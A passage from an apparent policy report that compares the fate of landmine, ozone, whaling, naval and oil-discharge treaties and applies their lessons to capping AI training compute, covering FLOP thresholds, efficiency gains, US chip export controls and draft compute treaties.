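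In their joint statement, the ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" and described a worsening threat, but said little about what mines could do. They may have wanted mainly to show resolve and act together, which would also explain why three Baltic governments with different military assessments gave notice on the same day. But the plans for new factories and stockpiles suggest that the exits are more than a gesture. On balance, there is better evidence that governments changed their view of the danger than that their armies changed their view of mines.

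Weak verification explains little about these withdrawals. The five governments gave formal notice and did not accuse other members of hiding mines. Better inspections would not have reassured them about Russia, because inspectors could not have gone there.

Verification mattered far more on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the Mine Ban Treaty. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying new mines that had maimed its soldiers. Cambodia said the mines were left over from old wars. Four days of fighting followed. Thailand asked for an explanation through the United Nations on 24 July, and Cambodia replied in October. A British mine expert who studied photographs told Reuters that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Yet in June 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026)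 still called for someone to establish whether anti-personnel mines were in circulation there. Inspectors with a right of access could have examined the ground within days.

The lack of penalties probably made leaving easier. The treaty does not restrict trade with non-parties, and the five had no large minefields, so they did not need the clearance money it helps to raise. In the earlier example, raising the penalty for leaving from 2 to 4 would have kept the government in the treaty at a 10 percent risk of war, but not at 20 percent. It is also hard to see who would have imposed a heavy penalty, since the five states' main partners are in NATO and the European Union and rely on the same border defences.

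### States that stayed and states that joined

Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty and was among at least 22 parties that expressed concern about the exits. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated Arctic, whereas Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Norway also helped create both bans and hosted the final talks on the landmine treaty. Finland and Poland became parties only in 2012, after years of hesitation. Each destroyed about a million mines, though Poland destroyed most of its stock before it joined. Both geography and attachment to the ban gave Norway more reason to stay than Finland had, so comparing the two countries cannot show which mattered more.

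Other exposed states have also stayed in the treaty. Moldova has Russian troops in a breakaway region, but its army is small and could not easily defend the country with minefields. Japan, which has territorial disputes with both Russia and China, is an island country and would fight mainly at sea and in the air. Even Belarus, Russia's ally and a neighbour of Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, is still a party. A state with an armed rival outside the treaty does not leave unless it expects mines to make a real difference against that rival.

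The states that joined recently support this. The Marshall Islands and Tonga gave up almost nothing, since neither expects a land invasion. Lebanon is a harder test because Israel, which it has fought repeatedly, remains outside the treaty and free to use mines. Lebanon could still gain from joining. Mines have done little to keep Israeli forces out, and many of those in its soil endanger its own farmers. Membership also strengthens its claim to help with clearing them.

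## Comparing the cases feature by feature

Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty in a pattern that theory predicts, but a single case can fit a theory by chance, so the table compares all six bans on eight features that might explain why some tightened and others eroded. The nuclear column describes the 1996 treaty.

| Feature | Ozone | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Whaling | Landmines |
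|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Good for most uses | Simulations, mainly for states with test data | Other weapons | Other weapons | Vegetable oils, other meat | Other weapons, in part |
| Producers | A few firms | Eight states have tested | Few known programmes, many capable laboratories | Eight declared stockpiles, many capable plants | Three countries | Dozens of states at one time |
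| Penalty for staying out | Trade ban | None | None | Limits on chemical trade | None in the treaty; US fishing sanctions in the 1980s | None |
| Tightening without new ratification | Yes, for listed chemicals | No | No | Yes, for the lists of chemicals | Yes, but members can object | No |
| Verification | National reports, air sampling by scientists | Worldwide sensors; no inspections until in force | Non-binding reports | Inspections | Mostly self-reporting | National reports, checks by campaigners |
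| Money for poorer members | Large fund | Little | Little | Little | Little | Aid for clearing mines |
| Terms of exit | One year's notice | Six months' notice, once in force | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice | Six months' notice, but not during a war |
| Armed rivals outside | Not relevant | Yes | A few | A few | Not relevant | Yes |

The ozone treaty has a favourable entry in almost every row, so its success alone cannot show which features mattered. With eight features and only six bans, many explanations would fit the record equally well. Bans that struggled despite having a given feature, or did well without it, help narrow down the explanations.

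### Conditions that negotiators inherit

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that substitutes help a ban tighten. Its parties phased out CFCs quickly as replacements came on sale, but took longer to phase out methyl bromide, which farmers defended. Whaling is the main counterexample. Vegetable oils had replaced whale oil before the moratorium, and few people now want the meat, yet three countries still hunt whales. Latvia's military commander said in 2024 that other weapons worked better than mines, but the following year Latvia gave notice that it was leaving the mine ban treaty. A good substitute removes the commercial reason for breaking a ban, but does little to restrain countries motivated by pride or fear.

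A ban should be easier to police when there are few producers. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, contrasts the few factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals with the millions of people who could trade illegally in endangered species. The number of potential traders made CITES, the treaty regulating that trade, much harder to enforce. But when a ban depends on a few countries, each has more power to block it. Only eight countries have ever tested nuclear weapons, and only three still hunt whales commercially.

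The landmine withdrawals are the clearest support for the idea that armed rivals outside a ban weaken it, because all five states that left were on or near Russia's border. Iran is a counterexample. It ratified the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, although Iraq, which had attacked it with gas in the 1980s, did not join until 2009. But United Nations inspectors had already destroyed most of Iraq's chemical weapons, which made joining safer for Iran. A rival outside a ban probably matters only if the banned weapon would be useful against it. Scharre and Lamberth, who also stress military value, report that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof consider a weapon's effectiveness the biggest influence on whether arms control succeeds.

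### Rules that negotiators write

American fishing sanctions are good evidence that penalties work, because their strength changed while the whaling itself stayed much the same. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium when it had fishing rights to lose. Once it lost those rights, the United States had much less influence. But nearly every country has joined the biological weapons treaty, which has no penalty for staying out. Most of them had no biological weapons to give up, so penalties may matter mainly to states that would lose something by joining.

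The ozone treaty's parties could tighten its limits without new ratification, which let them move from halving CFCs to ending them within five years. The whaling commission can change its rules just as fast, but members can object to a change and carry on as before. Quick procedures also depend on someone keeping the rules up to date. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 they added software for breaking into computer networks, but worded the rule so broadly that it also covered tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Companies protested, and governments had to negotiate again. Nelson recommends involving industry continuously, as the ozone treaty does through its technology panel.

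Verification worked well against CFC-11, since the illegal emissions fell soon after scientists traced them to eastern China. In Syria, inspectors proved that the government had used chemical weapons, but the government did not give them up. Downs and colleagues cite the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" and argue that exposing a violation matters mainly because of the response it provokes.

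The strongest evidence that money can persuade countries to join a ban is that China and India joined the ozone treaty after its members created a fund for developing countries. The treaty had offered these countries ten extra years to comply since 1987, so the fund was the main new attraction, although the trade restrictions were also beginning to take effect. Money can help a government that is unable to comply, but it does little to address a military threat. Ukraine suspended its participation in the landmine treaty during Russia's invasion, while donors were paying to clear its mines.

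Exit terms have the least support as an explanation. No state has left the biological weapons treaty, which requires only three months' notice, while five have left the landmine treaty, which requires six, though the landmine treaty's wartime rule may have affected when they left. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calculates that even four months would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. Finke also surveyed eight agreements, none of which specified conditions for ending altogether. The whaling moratorium had a date for review, but members never agreed on what result would justify lifting it.

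### Two rules for the same oil

The six bans differ in so many ways that the effect of any one rule is hard to isolate. The tanker rules that Barrett and Dannenberg likened to their tipping game offer a cleaner comparison, because governments applied both kinds of rule to the same ships.

After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its tanks with sea water for stability and wash out the others. The crew then pumped the oily water overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left in the tanks at about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. One rule limits the total discharge on a voyage to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the limit is

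100,000 / 15,000 ≈ 6.7 tons

A captain who pumped out all 400 tons would discharge sixty times the limit. According to Downs and colleagues, discharges between 1954 and 1978 were three to thirty times the legal limits of the time.

In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast water tanks on new oil tankers. The tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. The industry preferred limits on oil discharges, and most shipping states objected to the tank requirement, yet compliance with it was almost perfect.

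The difference came from who could catch a violator and what they could do next. To enforce the discharge limits at sea, a patrol had to catch the ship in the act. If the ship was far from the coast, only the country where it was registered could prosecute, and Szepes notes in *MARPOL 73/78* that these countries were generally reluctant to do so. Separate tanks were easy to check in any port, and the port could detain a ship without them, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Shipyards also had to build the tanks in before the ship sailed. Mitchell (1994) argues that the rules worked by preventing most violations.

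The costs are a little misleading because the recovered oil often belonged to the company that had hired the ship, so an independent tanker owner had less reason to save it. The equipment rule also came later, after a large spill off Britain in 1967 had made the public more concerned about oil pollution. Because the rule made violations both easier to see and costlier, the comparison cannot separate the effect of verification from that of penalties.

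Szepes reports that the oil released by ships fell from about 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s to 450,000 tons by 2007. But those figures include accidents, and governments added other rules in those years, so the separate tanks account for only part of the drop.

### Kyoto without Montreal's trade rules

Like the ozone treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 addressed a harm that spreads through the whole atmosphere. Many of the same governments negotiated it, and they again put limits on rich countries first. But they did not restrict trade with non-members, and countries could easily escape the penalty for missing a target.

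The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, left in December 2012. Japan and Russia remained parties but refused new limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting those limits took effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

On its own, the contrast between CFCs and fossil fuels is weak evidence for trade restrictions. A few companies made CFCs, whereas almost every business and household used coal, oil or gas. *Intergovernmental Institutions* observes that governments' positions on environmental problems, including climate change, reflect the material costs of both action and inaction. Those costs made fossil fuels much harder to give up than CFCs.

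A trade ban would also have been harder to write, because nearly everything countries trade takes energy to make, while customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. The ozone treaty's parties faced a smaller version of this problem when they considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. In 1993 they decided such a ban was not feasible.

HFCs allow a closer comparison because both treaties have covered them. Kyoto grouped them with five other kinds of greenhouse gas, and a country could meet its target by cutting any of them. In 2016, when world use of HFCs was still growing quickly, the ozone treaty's parties set separate limits for them, and use has since begun to fall. China and India, which had no limits under Kyoto, accepted these limits, and so did the United States.

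The gases were the same in both cases, but circumstances had changed by 2016. Companies had developed new substitutes, and China and India were richer than in 1997. The ban on trading HFCs with non-members has not yet begun. The comparison supports the ozone treaty's whole package, including separate limits for particular chemicals and a fund to pay for the change, more than trade restrictions alone.

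### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could hardly afford. In February 1922, in Washington, they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) gives the limits as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States opened the talks by offering to scrap 30 ships, half of them still under construction, totalling 846,000 tons, and eventually gave up 771,000 tons.

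The treaty treated other ships differently. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could build. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes how Japan and Britain shifted their efforts to cruisers, which the Japanese navy intended as substitutes for battleships. The treaty limited total aircraft carrier tonnage, but navies had so few carriers that most of the allowance was unused. It also let countries convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. Downs and colleagues note that two American conversions weighed about 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit.

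The navies and their budgets were the same for every type of ship, so the treaty's rules probably explain much of the shift from battleships to cruisers and carriers. Aircraft were improving anyway, which explains some of it too. By 1941 the limits looked badly out of date. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, points out that the battleships negotiators had carefully counted became the main targets of Japanese aircraft at the start of the Pacific war.

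The parties tried to close the gaps. Talks on smaller ships failed in 1927, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Each change needed a new conference and treaty, whereas the ozone treaty's parties could tighten limits at their regular meetings.

Costlow doubts that the Washington treaty changed much, because all three major naval powers already wanted to spend less. Japan's navy minister said there was no chance of building the fleet he had planned. But Japanese naval officials considered a fleet with 70 percent of American tonnage essential, and they accepted 60 percent because they expected to lose an unlimited naval arms race. The treaty also held back the United States, which could have built far more than Japan. So the treaty seems to have done more than record existing plans, though falling budgets made it much easier to sign.

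Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Under the exit clause, notice from one party ended the treaty for all, and the limits lapsed two years later. Many Japanese officers had resented Japan's lower tonnage ratio from the start, even though it also protected Japan from a larger American fleet. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, its military leaders had less interest in restraint. Better definitions of a cruiser probably would not have kept Japan in the treaty.

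### Does the problem decide the outcome?

A sceptic could accept these histories and still argue that the rules made little difference. Perhaps the type of problem determines both the rules that governments write and whether they obey them, a difficulty that also affects the statistical studies. Strict rules would then coincide with good results because both are more likely when the problem is easy.

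Downs and colleagues describe a case at the weak end of this pattern, in which Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution increased. The plan lacked penalties because the governments did not want to stop dumping, so a researcher who blamed the failure on the missing penalties would overlook why they were missing.

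Mitchell takes this objection seriously. His 2006 article describes four parts of a problem that can shape both a treaty's design and states' behaviour: their incentives, their ability to act, what they know about one another, and existing norms. But he also shows how to test the strongest version of the objection. If the problem determined the design, governments facing the same problem would always write the same rules. In treaties on open-ocean tuna fishing, they have variously used catch quotas, minimum fish sizes and closed seasons, and only some of the rules are binding. If every such treaty had a scientific committee, the problem might well require one, but governments evidently have some choice about the rest of the design.

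The tanker case is the best answer to the sceptic because governments wrote two kinds of rule for the same problem, and shipowners obeyed the more expensive one. The sceptic can reply that governments accepted the equipment rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. That helps explain why the rule passed, but not why shipowners obeyed it. The sceptic's stronger reply is that the success depended partly on existing differences among states, as Mitchell's 1994 article argues. Some states cared about clean seas and were able to act, and the same rule might have failed without them.

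Kyoto does much less to answer the objection, because fossil fuels and CFCs were such different problems. The history of HFCs helps answer it, but new substitutes arrived at about the time the rules changed, so their effects are hard to separate. The naval treaty partly supports both sides, because its rules influenced which ships the navies built, while Japan's changing ambitions decided how long the rules lasted.

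On this evidence, the nature of the problem limits what a treaty can achieve, but good rules can make a large difference within those limits. The effect of a rule also depends on the problem, which is why trade restrictions helped with CFCs but do little about HFC-23.

### Which features have the best support

The table ranks the eight features by how well the evidence supports them. The ranking is a judgement based on few cases, and adjacent features could easily swap places.

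| Strength of support | Negotiators can choose | Negotiators inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Penalties for staying out | Armed rivals outside |
| Fairly strong | Verification, if a penalty can follow | Substitutes |
| Moderate | A way to tighten without new ratification | – |
| Weak | Money for poorer members | Number of producers |
| Weakest | Terms of exit | – |

Penalties rank first among the choices because theory, the trade experiments and the fishing sanctions all support them. Verification ranks second because of the tanker and CFC-11 cases, but the Syrian case shows that it may achieve little alone. The evidence for tightening without ratification comes mostly from the ozone treaty. Money plausibly worked with China and India, but other incentives changed at about the same time. Among the inherited conditions, armed rivals explain where states left the landmine treaty better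 than any other feature does, but they don't explain what happened with ozone or whaling.

Negotiators can sometimes change conditions that seem fixed. Limits on CFCs created a market for substitutes. The equipment rule for tankers made the number of polluters matter less, because inspectors could check ships in port instead of watching every captain at sea. Armed rivals have been harder to deal with, as the ratification rule of the 1996 test ban shows.

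## AI compute as a thing to restrict: measurements and the record of chip controls

How well a ban works depends partly on what it bans. Most proposals for limiting AI by treaty would restrict compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI models and the chips that supply it.

### What the laws count

An AI language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, chips feed it text in short pieces called tokens, compare its guess at each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. One arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP, and a training run takes about six of them for each parameter and token:

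total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, would take about 80 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent of its top speed, a typical rate for large training runs. Ten thousand H100s would take about three days.

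More compute usually produces a more capable model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Its central estimate is that ten times the compute, with unchanged methods, adds about 0.39 points to a model's score on that scale, a little over a third of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Regulators like compute because they can measure it before a model exists, and several laws now use it as a measure of risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) supports giving governments the ability to pause AI development. It acknowledges that compute measures risk only indirectly, but favors it over testing for dangerous abilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

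| Law | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Developers must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP in training | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| US export rule (November 2026) | 12,000,000 units of processing performance in a data centre or linked group | Exporters need a licence if the site supplies that much to companies from China and certain other countries |

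None of these laws caps training compute. A 2023 US executive order also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can revise its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. This process resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

The export rule measures chips instead of training runs. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, a site with that many chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 39 days, but a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take more than ten years.

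### How compute compares with the things governments have banned

Compute is most like CFCs in how few companies make it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a few factories produce virtually all advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that chip output in 2025 depended mainly on two later steps, advanced packaging and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips at a few sites. Barnett, whose institute favours halting the development of dangerous AI, considers chips already sold much harder to track.

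Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100s would contain about $3 billion worth of chips and use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and most of the chips are in the United States. But 758 chips, the export rule's threshold, would cost about $24 million and need only about a megawatt, so they could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one.

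Civilian and military use are harder still to tell apart. The US government exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for customers, from its limits on remote access to data centres. Because the same chips can do either job, companies have to investigate their customers to know whether the exemption applies. Vaynman and Volpe put semiconductors in their "dead zone" because their civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish and because they are so widely used. A cap on training would instead require distinguishing between training models and running them. Barnett says the tools for doing this on a chip have not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

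Substitutes helped the ban on CFCs but would work against a cap on compute. Companies could obey the CFC ban and keep selling refrigerators because they had a safer refrigerant. With compute, a more efficient training method lets a developer stay under the cap and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent. The closest equivalent to a safer refrigerant is the stock of existing models, which people could keep using under a cap on new training.

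The industry would also give up more than DuPont did, since CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 was released in 2023. Governments expect military benefits from AI too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the export rule, lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of advanced AI. The landmine withdrawals suggest that the expected military benefits are the more serious problem for a treaty, because states left the landmine ban when they thought they might need the weapon against an armed rival.

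### Why a fixed cap loosens by itself

A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but the same amount of compute now trains a far better model. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute buys. If it triples each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows a model that would originally have needed

C × 3ᵗ

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training a model. With training efficiency tripling each year, after three years developers could stay within that cap and train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP over those three years. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, released by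 a Chinese company in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their cap. At the same rate of efficiency gains, developers could train an equally capable model within the cap 15 months later.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. The last column of the table uses 10²² FLOP because Scher and colleagues would leave runs below that size unmonitored.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Cap that holds capability still | Years until a 10²⁴ run needs only 10²² |
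|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a yearly tripling of efficiency, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of almost 60 in three years, from $100 million to about $1.7 million. Many more groups could then afford to break the FLOP cap, even if the cap stayed the same.

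### How fast efficiency is really rising

Several estimates find that the compute needed for a given AI result falls by a factor close to three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which it halves every six to eight months. These agree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. One is an informal guess by the head of the AI company Anthropic. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the cost of running models, not of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found a rate of several times a year in its survey of research on pre-training, the main stage of training.

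Ho and colleagues estimate that progress from better methods is about six times a year. They measured how much capability rises with compute alone in three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and attributed the remaining progress among leading models to better methods. But the three families gave estimates of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

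The high-end figure, about 60× per year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work. The paper follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, then averages the trends using weights the author chose by judgement.

If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, a fixed cap on compute would slow AI progress to a little over half its present speed. Leading models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the researchers' scale, and better methods alone would still add about 0.3, though the estimated range is 0.1 to 0.5.

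There is a good argument that all these rates are too high for developers working under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Those improvements, together with others from the literature, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, or a factor of at most about 1.5 a year.

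Most of the remaining efficiency gains seem to come from methods that help more as models grow. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level. The industry may therefore have gained much of its efficiency by building larger models, which a cap would forbid. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this idea, in which capability eventually stops rising if compute stays fixed.

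But Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their experiments provide little direct evidence about runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a long-lasting cap, developers might design methods for small training runs, which large companies now have little reason to do. AI systems that do AI research could speed up this work. A gain of three to six times a year is a reasonable assumption for the next few years, but nobody has evidence from a long period of fixed compute.

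### Other ways around a cap

A developer could spread one training run over many sites. Chips in a normal run exchange results after every step. This requires very fast connections, so developers put the chips close together. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges results. Ten sites just below the US export threshold could then complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 39 days, if they lost no efficiency. The export rule counts linked data centres as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Splitting up the chips therefore does not avoid the legal limit, but regulators would still have to discover the links. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

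Developers can also use more compute after training, which a cap on training doesn't restrict. Models that reason step by step often do better if they run for longer. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model could write a million tokens of reasoning for 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It could do that 45 million times before matching the compute used to train it. Barnett notes that if dangerous results need very long runs, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments already monitor.

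Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save even more compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of R1. One with 32 billion parameters did better than the same starting model did when DeepSeek instead trained it to reason by trial and error. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass of training on them would have taken about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁴, though the small model's original training had taken far more. Distillation mainly spreads abilities that some model already has, so it is most useful to countries behind the leader. Under a cap, any powerful model trained earlier would remain a lasting problem because its abilities could be distilled into other models.

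The number of chips would probably keep growing too, since companies need them to run existing models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which compute doubles every six months. A country six months behind the frozen frontier would need 12 months to reach it if it secretly resumed training at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later. These figures come from an invented scenario, but the warning time would shrink at any positive rate of compute growth.

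### American chip controls since 2022

US controls on chip exports to China are the nearest thing to a real trial of restricting compute. They are rules that one government imposed on companies that use its technology, not an agreement, and that government can change them whenever it likes.

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most powerful AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
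| October 2023 | New limits cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the old ones | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule would require licences worldwide | No change; officials dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials consider H200 exports case by case | Looser |
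| November 2026 | Licences required for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The 2022 US rule restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, much as navies built cruisers just inside the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s. The US government closed this loophole after a year, faster than the naval powers closed theirs, because it did not have to negotiate.

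The US government could relax its chip controls as quickly as it tightened them. Morrison Foerster reports that the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and American allies. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Trump then agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The arrangement came with a 25 percent tariff. *US imposes new chip sanctions aimed at China* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan left-wing outlet, adds that Trump and his commerce secretary feared China would retaliate by withholding rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

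The reversal in November 2026 came four days after Huang resigned amid a security scandal. The Commerce Department issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The World Socialist Web Site describes a long dispute in which both accused the department of doing too little to stop evasion.

The rule addresses a gap that had existed since 2022. Instead of importing a chip, a Chinese company could rent one over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply more than the threshold to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (ChinaTechNews, *US moves to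 block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Singapore's government replied that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

Smugglers had found simpler routes. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If they were all H100s, 140,000 chips would be enough for about 185 data centres at the new threshold. The wide range matters as much as the central estimate, because a treaty's inspectors would start with the same uncertainty about where the chips are.

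### The effect on Chinese developers

The controls have made chips scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, more than money, was his company's main problem. But the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

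Nobody knows how large that gap would have been without the controls, so it does not measure their effect. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. According to Epoch AI's list of Anson Ho's work, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Some of the Chinese firms' progress comes from copying or learning from American methods, which chip controls do little to prevent.

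By late 2026 the Chinese government was itself restricting imports. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to late October. But Reuters reports that Beijing limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. That is more than four times Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about a month. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

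Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, say American pressure could speed up the shift to Chinese-made chips. They have an interest in saying so, but Beijing's import limits also suggest a move in that direction. If China succeeds, the chip supply will be less concentrated, and a later treaty will be harder to verify.

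The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put less pressure on outsiders to build a rival industry than American chip controls put on China, because a country could escape the restrictions by joining the treaty or keeping to its limits. China cannot regain access to American chips by limiting its own AI training, because the United States has not offered that exchange or accepted such a limit itself.

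## Proposed compute agreements tested against the record

A treaty could give countries access to chips in return for limiting their AI training, an exchange that American export controls do not offer. Researchers have drafted several compute treaties since 2023. No government has adopted one, but the drafts are detailed enough to compare with treaties that have tightened or eroded.

### Three drafts

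*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on building, possessing, or using AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, which would outlaw many existing models. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as outside audits. The parties would later negotiate over an agency to check compliance. That agency could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

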